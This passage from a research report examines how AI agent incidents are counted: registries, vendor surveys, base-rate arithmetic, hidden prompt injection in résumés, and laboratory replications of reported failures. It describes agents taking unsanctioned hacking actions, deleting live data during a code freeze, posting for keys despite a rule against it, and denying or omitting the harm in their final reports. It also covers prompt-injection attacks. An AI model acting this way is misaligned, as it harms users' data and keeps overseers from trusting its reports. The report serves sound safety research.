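Their main finding is that 82 per cent of the failures involved more than one layer. Both of the first-round coders, which decided which layers each failure involved, were language models. In the first check, the same model coded all the candidates twice, with differently worded instructions. In the second, a model from another company repeated the coding. The first author settled the disagreements.

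Telukunta and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement after adjusting for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. The adjustment matters here because most candidates did not qualify, and two coders who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time without much skill. The models from different companies agreed on 331 of the 363 candidates, or 91 per cent. Their kappa was 0.643, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75 per cent agreement. The model checked against itself scored 0.83, but that mainly shows that the wording of the instructions made little difference, since a model can repeat its own mistakes consistently.

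Settling the disagreements from the second check added 13 incidents, one of which the first author later removed, so the corpus grew from 50 failures to 62. If the compilers had relied on one model, they would have missed almost a fifth of the final corpus.

The headline figure of 82 per cent depends on the least reliable labels, those for the additional layers involved in a failure. The two models' lists of these layers had an average overlap of 0.173, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means nothing in common. The models might still agree that a failure involved several layers, so the 82 per cent figure could still hold. But claims about which layers tend to fail together have much less support, and much of the argument for the framework depends on those claims.

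The choice of main layer is more stable, but the method partly determines it. Telukunta and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it, starting with the individual agent. They assigned 84 per cent of failures to the individual agent layer, and acknowledge that their rule favours it.

They also describe the record as "young and accelerating", but they count 37 failures from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about 19 a year. The drop probably reflects delays in disclosure rather than a real slowdown. If disclosures take as long as those in Manifold's ledger, many failures from the spring and summer of 2026 had not become public when the paper appeared that August. Other researchers can check the coding because Telukunta and colleagues published the models' responses and the program that processed them.

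### Broader databases

Older AI incident collections cover more than agents. Their compilers count different things, so totals from two collections are not comparable even when both use the word "incident".

| Collection | What an entry stands for | How entries are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or vulnerability | Compilers search 17 kinds of source |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm | Editors review submissions and group reports |
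| OECD monitor | An incident or a hazard | Software groups news articles |
| AIAAIC | An incident or a controversy about AI, algorithms or automation | Editors select public sources by hand |

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to record publicly documented allegations but does not require them to rule on every factual claim. Editors group all reports about one event under one incident number. Incident 1604, the Hugging Face attack, has 12 reports, while some other incidents have only one.

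Counting reports as incidents can inflate a total considerably. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, and the database's incident numbers have since passed 1,800. Globaïa's *Real-world incident record* gives the database's size as over 5,000 entries, probably because Globaïa counted reports. Totals for past years also change as editors add older cases, as Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

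The OECD's monitor is much larger, with over 14,000 entries by Globaïa's count, but its entries are much more mixed. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) concerns a deletion that disabled a rental-management company's platform for 30 hours. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) is based on news that a start-up had raised $6 million, and its summary includes the sentence "No actual incidents have been reported yet". OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps as Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Outpaces* (2026) is based on a vendor's research about what might go wrong.

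The monitor covers hazards by design, so such entries belong in it, but counting them as failures would be a mistake. Pustozerova and colleagues use the monitor's totals to illustrate the growth in AI incidents. Unless press releases from security companies are removed first, those totals can rise because companies issue more press releases, even if agents don't fail more often.

Several collections showing the same trend don't count as separate pieces of evidence, because they can share sources. Kumar and colleagues searched existing incident databases, and over half of the CASE corpus came from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to relabel incidents from the same database, because there are too many to classify by hand. An error in a newspaper story can therefore spread to all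 of these collections.

### What the compilers sell

Many of those who compile registries have a commercial interest in agent failures. In August 2026 Anaconda (2026) announced that it had bought Enkrypt AI, which sells software for securing AI models and agents. The Agent Incident Registry paper, whose authors all work for Anaconda, discloses the conflict. Its authors also planned a corrections process independent of the company, but it was not running when they froze the data.

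A security company benefits if customers believe that incidents are common and severe. The compilers worked against that interest by separating realised harm from demonstrated capability, which reduces the list from 336 records to 81 cases of actual damage.

Other vendors mix incidents with demonstrations. PointGuard AI (2026) announced a tracker with nearly 80 "security incidents", some of which are demonstrated vulnerabilities. The company claimed in its press release of 18 February that more than half had occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, although only 49 days of the year had passed. Oso's *Introducing Agents Gone Rogue* lists failures, exploits and defences together. Engineers might find useful examples in either list, but neither total is a meaningful count of incidents.

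Non-profits that compile incident registries also need funding. The AI Incident Database announced a one-year trial in which AI safety and compliance organisations would get early access to its data and "direct input into the development of the database". Readers should know about this arrangement, although it doesn't show that the partners have influenced any entry.

Selection can also distort a list whose compilers have no commercial interest in it. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's staff took 18 cases from their own evaluations, where they had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. After a quick review, they picked the ones they found most interesting. Another 24 cases came from public documents that a language-model agent had searched. METR discloses this, and the list is useful for seeing what agents can do, but how often a behaviour appears in it mostly reflects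 what METR found interesting.

### Uses that don't need a rate

Before giving an agent access to a live database, an engineer can search a registry for earlier deletions and see what those agents could access. One well-sourced case is enough to show that the danger is real, however the compilers found it. Test designers can also look for kinds of failure they have overlooked. For example, a test in which every problem begins with a malicious message would miss all 92 failures in the full Agent Incident Registry that involved no attacker.

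Permanent numbers also help readers avoid counting the same incident twice. If a consultancy, a journalist and a researcher all cite AIR-2025-0061, a reader can tell that they all mean Replit's deletion. Readers can't identify incidents this way in a composite account, but the firm that writes one could still tell an independent reviewer which numbered incidents it used.

A registry can also establish a minimum number of incidents. If the sources and labels are right, there were at least 81 harmful events of the kind Kumar and colleagues counted, but nobody can work out from this how many more there were. Enkrypt AI suggests that users could query the registry to test a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents". A query would show whether that is true of the recorded incidents, but not whether it is true of agent incidents in general. Kumar and colleagues reject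 using their counts to rank risks.

The records contain the least information about safeguards. For 390 of the 487, the sources don't establish what happened to the safeguards, and the registry's field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. The registry shows that agents have destroyed data without any attacker involved, but security teams can't use it to estimate how often requiring a person's approval would have prevented the loss, because companies where someone refused the command in time had little reason to publish anything.

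## Surveys and estimates of how often incidents happen

The number of agent incidents that reach a registry, a newspaper or a regulator is the product of four quantities:

> reports received = exposure × true rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Exposure is the amount of agent use in which an incident could have happened, for example the number of agents in service for a year. The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The chance of detection is the share of incidents that somebody notices, and the chance of reporting is the share of noticed incidents that somebody reports.

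In this invented example, twice as many agents are in service in the second year and companies are twice as willing to report:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents in service | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| True rate | 2% | 2% |
| Incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Incidents noticed (half) | 100 | 200 |
| Share of noticed incidents reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports received | 10 | 40 |

Reports quadruple even though each agent is as safe as before. If the true rate halved in the second year, reports would still double.

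Estimating the true incident rate requires knowing what share of incidents companies notice and report, as well as how many agents are in use. Suppose 20,000 agents produced 40 reports, but an analyst can say only that companies notice between 25 and 75 per cent of incidents and report between 5 and 40 per cent of those. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 16 incidents per 100 agents.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents. Those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Agents may have become less reliable, but wider use and developers' searches of their own old logs could also explain the rise. The slower growth in attacks fits any of these explanations, because many of the attacks in the catalogue are demonstrations, whose number depends on how many researchers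 are looking. For similar reasons, NASA, which runs the confidential reporting system for US aviation, warns against treating its own counts as rates.

### Five surveys, from 20 to 98 per cent

Surveys can reach companies that have published nothing about their incidents, and anonymity gives those companies less reason to withhold them. Three results circulate widely. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, put the share of firms with an incident at 88 per cent. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, put it at 65 per cent. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) gave a figure of one in five.

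Two less familiar results differ widely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) gives 47 per cent, and Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) gives 98 per cent.

| Survey | Result | What respondents reported | Who answered | When | Who paid or gave support |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
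| Economist Enterprise | 98% | A disruptive agent-related incident | 804 executives, all at companies running agents | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | Rubrik |
| Gravitee | 88% | An experienced or suspected security or privacy incident in the past year | 750 technology leaders | Dec 2025 | Gravitee |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 65% | An agent-related incident in the past year | 418 IT and security professionals | Jan 2026 | Token Security |
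| Cloud Security Alliance | 47% | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 445 IT and security professionals | Sep and Nov 2025 | Zenity |
| NeuralTrust | 19.5% | A security incident related to agents, at any time | 164 security and data leaders | Aug–Sep 2025 | NeuralTrust |

All five sponsors sell products that companies might buy because they fear agent incidents. Token Security and Zenity also helped write the questionnaires they paid for. A sponsor has little reason to prefer a narrow question to a broad one, though that doesn't make the answers false.

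NeuralTrust asked respondents, "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" and 32 said yes. However, 46 per cent of respondents worked for organisations that had not started using agents. If none of the 32 worked for those organisations, about 36 per cent of respondents whose organisations had at least begun a trial reported an incident. By contrast, Economist Enterprise surveyed only companies that were running agents and had annual revenue of at least $500 million.

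Company size matters because these surveys measure the share of organisations with *at least one* incident. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others, a company with *n* agents has this chance of at least one:

> 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of an incident, the chance that a company has at least one incident is 10 per cent with 10 agents, 63 per cent with 100 and 98 per cent with 400. Two surveys could therefore produce company incident rates of 20 and 98 per cent even if the agents in both were equally safe.

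The Cloud Security Alliance published its two results five days apart. The 18-point gap between them is too large to be due to chance, since two random samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about 7 points. Differences in the questions or the respondents probably explain much of the gap, because both surveys asked about the previous year and the two periods largely overlap. Incidents may also have become more common in the months between the surveys.

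It is mostly unclear how the pollsters found their respondents. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) names the polling company, Opinion Matters, and describes the sample as 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain, at firms with at least 250 staff. The Cloud Security Alliance says only that it ran its surveys online. If people who have dealt with an incident are more willing to answer questions about incidents, the results will be too high, and a larger sample would not correct this.

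Respondents can also miss incidents, which lowers the reported rate. In the survey that produced the 65 per cent, 68 per cent of respondents were confident they could see which agents their organisation had, yet 82 per cent had discovered unknown ones in the past year. Respondents can't report incidents caused by agents they don't know about. A company may therefore start reporting incidents only because its monitoring has improved.

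Survey results also vary greatly depending on whether they count near misses. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of executives had seen an AI-related "security issue or close call". SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes another survey in which 65 per cent of respondents reported agents acting outside their intended scope, 29 per cent with a measurable impact and 36 per cent with a near miss. SecureWorld presents the 29 per cent as a share of the affected companies, but since 29 and 36 add up to 65, both are probably shares of everyone surveyed.

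IBM's figure for 2026 has a different denominator. According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), incidents involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13 to 21 per cent of all breaches. If 100 of 1,000 organisations had one breach each and 21 of those breaches involved AI, only about 2 per cent of the organisations would have had an AI breach. The share can also rise without any more AI breaches if other kinds of breach become less common. For example, 13 AI breaches are 13 per cent of 100 breaches but 21 per cent of 62.

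### How "suspected" dropped out

Gravitee's announcement of the 88 per cent figure refers to firms that had "experienced or suspected" an incident. It doesn't give the two groups separately, so readers can't tell how many firms had confirmed an incident. A firm that saw an odd log entry and never found the cause could count the same as one that lost a database.

Gravitee itself also dropped the qualification in its March release on healthcare firms, which opens by claiming that over 80 per cent of firms across all major industries "are reporting AI-related security breaches and data leaks". The news site DIGIT kept "suspected" but changed "incident" to "breach", which suggests that someone gained access or data leaked.

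OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* repeats a passage from the technology publication VentureBeat in which 88 per cent simply "reported AI agent security incidents". The passage gives the sample as 919 executives and practitioners rather than 750 technology leaders. The Agent Report, in a guide, describes the sample as 919 organisations, although several respondents could work for the same one, and says that 88 per cent of enterprises have had "at least one" incident. It treats the figure as established and argues from it that insurers will either exclude claims about agents or demand certified security.

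Some citations make a survey's source hard to trace or get it wrong. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) correctly keeps the wording "confirmed or suspected" but cites the news site Help Net Security, so readers have to go through a news story to learn who ran the survey. The newsletter No-Code IRL credits Gravitee with results from a VentureBeat survey, in which 18 per cent had a confirmed incident and 36 per cent had a near miss, or 54 per cent together. *The agent security gap*, a repost of VentureBeat's report, gives the sample size as 107 and warns that the respondents selected themselves and are not a probability sample. The newsletter's error would lead readers to think that the 54 per cent came from a survey of more than 900 people.

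The other two popular figures changed in similar ways. NeuralTrust asked about incidents but wrote "breach" in its summary, and *AI Agent Traps* (Arslan, 2026) repeats the claim that one in five organisations has had an agent-related breach. Directly after that claim, NeuralTrust's summary adds that 40 per cent "estimate financial losses of $1–10 million", but the report later shows that these respondents were estimating what a major incident *would* cost.

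IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that 65 per cent of enterprises had an incident "resulting in data exposure, operational disruption, and financial losses". In the Cloud Security Alliance's results, 61 per cent reported data exposure, 43 per cent disruption and 35 per cent a financial cost, so no more than 35 per cent can have suffered all three. Those percentages probably refer only to the companies with incidents, in which case the maximum is 23 per cent of everyone surveyed.

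### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Researchers can estimate how often incidents happen much more precisely when they know the total number of cases, though such estimates usually answer a narrower question. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Some applicants hide text in a résumé, such as white letters on a white page, so that screening software reads it but a recruiter doesn't see it.

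The main detector first applies rules that pick out text in tiny type or in nearly the same colour as the background. A language model then judges whether someone hid the text deliberately or a template left it there by accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03 per cent. Checking each résumé took 1.35 seconds on average and cost about a hundredth of a cent, or roughly $20 for the whole collection.

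Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated that 86.1 per cent of flagged résumés contained hidden manipulation. Removing the false alarms lowers the rate to about 0.9 per cent. They call this a conservative lower bound because the detector also misses an unknown number of cases. They inspected 100 of the 61,151 résumés that two detectors had both passed as clean and found no manipulation. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a Wilson interval for 0 out of 100 extends to 3.7 per cent, or more than 2,200 missed résumés.

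The definition of prompt injection affects the estimate even more than the errors do. Over 90 per cent of the flagged résumés hid keywords, such as skills the applicant wanted the software to notice, but no instructions. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models became common in recruitment. If prompt injection means only hidden instructions, the paper's percentages imply about 139 cases, or roughly one résumé in 1,400.

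The estimated rate of hidden text in résumés can depend heavily on the choice of detector. Researchers tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100. DataSentinel found 87, but it also raised so many false alarms that it must have flagged over 9,000 résumés. A company that relied on PromptGuard's flags would have estimated the rate at about 0.1 per cent, while one that relied on DataSentinel's would have estimated it at over 90 per cent.

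In hireEZ's applicant-matching product, the share of résumés that were flagged fell from around 1.5 per cent in mid-2024 to about 1 per cent in late 2025, but the estimated number of such résumés rose because more people applied. The abstract of the paper reporting these figures mentions a noticeable increase in prevalence over the past one to two years, which is hard to reconcile with the falling share.

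Zhang and colleagues counted attempts rather than incidents. They measured how common hidden text was, how it changed over time, what form it took and who used it, but not whether it got anyone an interview. The study still suggests how much public catalogues leave out. Only two of the 72 incidents in the wild in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* were prompt injections, while a single recruitment company had about 139 attempts in its files, none of which would have been reported in the news.

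### Ten runs out of 122

In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2 per cent (Wilson interval 4.5 to 14.4 per cent).

The rate applies only to that test, in which AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. A rate per run is also hard to apply to ordinary work, because an agent has more chances to go wrong in a long run than in a short one.

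In Anthropic's first review of its own evaluations, 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved break-ins at real organisations. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high, but both can be correct because the tests differed and AISI counted a wider range of actions.

Another weakness of the interval around AISI's figure is that the formula assumes every run has the same chance of going wrong, but AISI pooled seven models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs that went wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol for one, and the other five models for none.

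Suppose, for illustration, that AISI had divided the runs about equally, with 17 or 18 for each model. Mythos 5 would then have gone out of bounds in about half of its runs, with an interval of roughly 30 to 75 per cent. The five models with no such runs would have had a combined interval of 0 to about 4 per cent. The pooled range of 4.5 to 14.4 per cent would not have overlapped either interval. It would also have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, even if no model's behaviour had changed.

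Pooling is also misleading for predicting how the next model will behave. AISI's 122 results come from only seven models, so they are not independent evidence for that prediction, and most of the problems came from one model.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

If two people search for the same kind of incident, the overlap between their lists gives a clue to how many they both missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. For two lists, the formula is:

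> estimated total = size of list one × size of list two / number on both lists

Zhang and colleagues did not make this calculation themselves, but their work provides the numbers for an example. In addition to their main detector, they built one that compares a picture of each page with the text that software extracts from it. Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés. The main detector flagged 793, the picture-based one flagged 602, and 517 were flagged by both.

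The two detectors flagged 878 different résumés between them. The picture-based detector flagged 602 and the other flagged 793, so 517 were flagged by both. The picture-based detector therefore found 65 per cent of the résumés that the other flagged. If it found the same share of all résumés with hidden text, there would be about 923 in total, and the two detectors would have missed about 45.

That estimate is too high because it includes false alarms, which rarely appear on both lists. The manual checks suggest that about 683 of the main detector's cases and 558 of the other's were genuine, including all 517 on both lists. With these counts, the formula gives a total of 737 genuine cases. The detectors found about 724 of them, which leaves 13 that both missed.

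The estimate of thirteen is probably too low. The formula works only if appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other. Both detectors used the same language model, GPT-5, and both looked for text that software can extract but people can't see, so they may well have missed the same cases. When detectors miss the same cases, their lists overlap more, which makes them seem more complete than they are.

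Copying between lists causes the same error on a larger scale. If one compiler finds 200 of 1,000 incidents and another independently finds 150, on average 30 will be on both lists, and the formula correctly gives 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000. If the second compiler instead copies 100 entries from the first list and finds only 50 independently, 10 of which are also on the first list, the overlap is 110 and the estimate drops to 273.

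The existing registries of agent incidents can't support a simple capture-recapture estimate, because the compilers of newer ones drew on older ones. The copied entries increase the overlap between lists and make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be far too high if one compiler reads only security advisories and another only newspapers, because few incidents will be on both lists. It will also be too high if compilers fail to notice that two entries describe the same event. Comparing public lists can't reveal incidents that companies kept entirely to themselves, because those had no chance of appearing on any list.

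### Who could supply the denominators

Companies that run agent platforms are in the best position to measure exposure because their systems can log every session and command. They sometimes publish rates based on these logs. The Agent Report, for example, cites Anthropic's finding that users approved 93 per cent of the permission requests they saw. Calculating an incident rate would also require a count of the approved commands that destroyed something, which the platform may not have because the customer is often the one who discovers the damage.

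Security vendors hold similar data on their customers. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) describes a report by Orca Security based on readings from more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. The report states how many organisations it covers, and its data do not depend on anyone's memory. But it covers which AI software these organisations run and how well they have secured it, so it helps estimate exposure rather than how often incidents happen. Orca's customers may also be more careful than companies that don't buy such products.

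Insurers could supply both the number of incidents and the measure of exposure needed to calculate a rate. They know how many policies they have sold and for how long, and they investigate claims before paying them, which would remove most of the "suspected" incidents. Their figures would still leave out near misses, losses too small to claim and anything the policy excludes. The number of policies is also a crude measure of exposure unless insurers ask how many agents each customer runs and what those agents can access. It isn't clear that any insurer has yet published claims involving AI agents as a separate category.

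## Rebuilding reported incidents in the laboratory

Even a perfect count of agent incidents would not show why they happened. Reports often describe only the outcome, but when one names a cause, researchers can test it. If a shared database led to the Replit deletion, agents given a similar job would be expected to destroy live data when the database is shared and leave it alone when it isn't. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes ROGUE-AI, a system that researchers at Texas A&M University built to run such tests on public reports.

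### From a report to an experiment

The researchers break each report into a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action by the agent and the resulting harm. The report's claim is that the hazard makes the harm more likely. For any one model, the size of the effect is:

> effect = P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without the hazard)

The researchers add or remove the hazard themselves. They don't compare companies that had the hazard with companies that didn't, so other differences between companies can't distort the result. Language models do most of the work, in six steps:

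1. Search agents find public reports and check each one against the most detailed source available. Of 253 incidents, they confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76. Two conflicted with their sources, including a story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.
2. The system keeps verified incidents in which the agent chose the harmful action, and sorts them into 38 classes by setting and cause. It starts with the best-documented incidents in each class. The researchers ended up with 108 replications of 96 incidents.
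3. A builder agent recreates the setting offline with invented data. It uses facts from the report and its primary sources, and fills the gaps with neutral defaults.
4. The builder also makes a matched control, which keeps the task and whatever makes the harmful action attractive but removes the hazard. A model from another company reviews the build.
5. A deliberately reckless script must cause harm in the incident version but not in the control. A careful script must cause none in either.
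6. Five current models from four companies attempt the task three times in each version. An ordinary program then inspects the files, messages or payments to decide whether harm occurred.

The researchers have to repeat the runs because the same model can act differently each time. In a replication involving unapproved wiki edits, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in one of its first three sessions and in 12 of 30 later ones. The researchers also don't rely on the agents' own reports. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful sessions, the final message omitted or denied the harm.

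One of the clearest results comes from the replication of an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. The models used a browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions.

### Why 89 per cent and 18 to 33 per cent are both correct

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent of its replications, counting a replication as reproduced if a single session caused harm. But each of the five models made the reported mistake in only 18 to 33 per cent of its incident sessions.

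Each replication included at least 15 sessions across the five models. If every session independently had a 25 per cent chance of harm, about 99 per cent of replications would have produced at least one harmful session (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Only 57 of the 108 did, because the harm was concentrated in certain replications. All five models caused harm in 18 of them.

The researchers then returned to those 51. They tried older or weaker models on some and altered the builds of others, and both methods raised the total.

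| Stage | Newly reproduced | Running total | Share of 108 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five current models | 57 | 57 | 53% |
| Older or weaker models, same build | 23 | 80 | 74% |
| Altered builds | 16 | 96 | 89% |

The session rates come only from the first stage, so for the five current models the figure comparable to 89 per cent is 53 per cent. The researchers also used a stricter standard, calling a replication "supported" if the incident version caused harm significantly more often than the control, after a correction for testing many replications at once. One harmful session in 15 would not have been enough. In the main runs, 32 of the 108 replications, or 30 per cent, met this standard.

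The 23 successful reproductions with older or weaker models show that some model can make the reported mistake. In one, the small model Llama-3.1-8B reproduced a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer. The researchers conclude that current models no longer make these mistakes, but 15 sessions without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20 per cent.

Every model caused harm in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. A reckless script had already failed to cause harm in the controls, so the low rate mainly confirms that the researchers built them properly. In seven of the reproduced replications, however, five of them rated "supported", the control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard.

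A clean control also cannot identify the most important cause when several were necessary. Either separate databases or a permission check that stopped the agent's command would have protected Lemkin's data, so a report that blamed the lack of either one could pass the test.

### The Replit reconstruction

In the rebuilt Replit incident, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search for executives in a demonstration app, while the agent's standing instructions include a code freeze. According to a project file, the test and live versions share a database. The test program recreates the table of executives each time it runs, so an agent that tests its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

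The models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna did not delete the records in any of its 66 sessions, which puts its true rate below about 6 per cent. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their makers' commercial coding products. Both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither deleted anything in three attempts.

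The experiment shows that a shared database can turn an ordinary repair into a loss of live data, but not that this happened to Lemkin in July 2025. The researchers had neither Replit's logs nor the original conversation, and the models they tested are newer than the incident. Every session also contained a task designed to lead the agent to the hazard, so "about half" is not an estimate of how many coding agents with a shared database will delete it.

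How the agent deleted the data is also uncertain. Replit's chief executive, quoted in Fortune (2025), confirmed only that the agent had deleted data from the live database. The AI Incident Database's copy of *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) quotes the agent as saying that it "ran database commands without permission", with no mention of a test program. According to the news site LatestLY, the agent said it had run a database "push" command without asking.

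If that is right, the replication tests a different decision from the one in the incident. An agent that runs a test may not realise that it will destroy anything, whereas sending a command straight to a database during a freeze is a more obvious breach. The agent's statements are weak evidence, so a test program may still have caused the loss, but none of these three accounts supports that explanation. Separating the databases, as Replit later did, would prevent the loss of live data in either case.

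A replication can also test remedies, which an incident report can only suggest. The researchers added a note after every tool output in the replications that each model had failed most often. In the Replit case, the note warned that the tests would delete the live database. Notes of this kind cut harm to 1 in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to no more than 62 per cent for the other models. With a neutral note of the same length, harm occurred in 83 to 98 per cent of sessions. Repeating the user's rule, such as a code freeze, did little better, at 67 to 80 per cent.

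### What the rebuilders had to guess

Incident reports seldom give the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output that preceded the harmful step. Anyone rebuilding an incident has to fill these gaps, and their choices affect the result. Eleven of the 51 replications that failed in the main runs lacked a product detail that the report had left out. In four attacks, for example, the product displayed images in the agent's replies, which sent data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Once the researchers supplied the missing details, eight of the 11 replications worked.

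They also tested how much the results depend on the builder by having GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 sessions with the new builds and in 11 of 33 with the old ones. These overall rates were close, but the two versions gave the same result, reproduced or not, for only 6 of the 11 incidents. Some of the mismatches may be due to chance, since each version had only about three sessions. Even so, the pattern across many replications is more reliable than the result for any one report.

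Twelve replications never produced the reported harm. For seven of them, the reports described the destructive command but little of what led up to it. In another, a replication of EchoLeak, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the hidden request as an attack and refused it. The refusal does not cast doubt on the original report, because Aim Security had made the attack work on the real product and Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

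Some incidents can only be partly rebuilt. For the break-in at Hugging Face, the researchers could not recreate the weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure, so they tested an earlier step, in which agents began to use a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents on a task that required a key and withheld the key from half of them. Of those 35 agents, 11 posted requests for the key when a line in a configuration file listed a message board, but no agent posted when the same line listed a read-only service instead.

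In a further test, a rule forbade agents to message other agents, but 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. The instructions included a sentence about scoring that does not appear in the original reports, which may have put extra pressure on the agents. None of this shows why agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

### Agents of Chaos

Researchers can also put agents in a realistic setting and see what goes wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, chat channels, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access on isolated machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. The paper describes 11 cases of failure, the last of which happened after the two weeks ended.

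In the first case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told the agent a made-up password and then pressed it to delete the email that contained the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it reset its own email setup instead, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the setup.

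In another case, the researchers planted an email containing an invented social security number in an agent's mailbox. The agent refused a direct request for the number but revealed it when asked for the contents of the email.

These cases differ from field incidents in that the attackers were colleagues of the owners, the participants wanted to find failures, and some of the secrets were planted. People also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents had wider permissions than a careful company would grant. Most of the cases therefore belong under demonstrated capability, although the effects sometimes went beyond the test machines. For example, one agent published an account of the password case on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

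The cases are better documented than most field incidents because the researchers published the full chat log. They also describe five attempts in which the agents did not fail as expected. But they did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and several people failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. Without the total number of attempts, a failure rate cannot be calculated from the eleven failures, and Shapira and colleagues state that they did not set out to estimate one. The study also had no matched controls, so their explanations of why the agents failed remain hypotheses.

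Kodathala, who proposes an authorisation system of his own, turned the cases into eight attack scenarios and tried them on 15 models. The share of attacks refused varied widely by model, from 38 to 100 per cent among those he tested fully. His abstract calls the source "a published corpus of real agent incidents". The events did happen, but in staged tests, and someone who reads only that phrase could easily mistake them for failures in ordinary use.

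### 1,054 tests, all with an attacker

Many agent security tests do not start from incidents. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often agents obey instructions hidden in the material they read. In one test, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews tells the agent to book an appointment. The researchers wrote 17 user requests and 62 attacker instructions with GPT-4's help, corrected them by hand, and combined every request with every instruction to make 1,054 test cases. Because the cases reuse the same 79 components, they are much less varied than the total suggests.

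Kumar and colleagues compared the InjecAgent test cases with their registry. Every test case has an attacker, but 92 of the registry's 487 records describe failures without one, and 87 of those involved actual harm. The test cases also cover only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

The 92 records include robots and some events in which the agent itself did not act, and InjecAgent was not designed to cover either. It is fairer to compare InjecAgent with the 38 attacker-free failures in which a system built on generative AI took the action. Even then, an agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a live database that it mistook for a test copy.

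The replications suggest that this gap matters. Of the 72 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue that caused harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker. For all five models, replications without an attacker also caused harm more often than replications of prompt injection, with rates of 26 per cent and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks still need testing because tools or add-ons that were malicious or had been altered after approval caused harm more often than either, in 49 to 73 per cent of sessions.

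### Could a composite be replicated?

An engineer could build the setting in the invented composite about deleted test files, where an agent with an over-broad access key is asked to delete old files and nobody has to approve its commands. If agents then deleted current files, the experiment would show that this combination is dangerous, but it would not test an incident report, because none of the three companies behind the composite had that combination.

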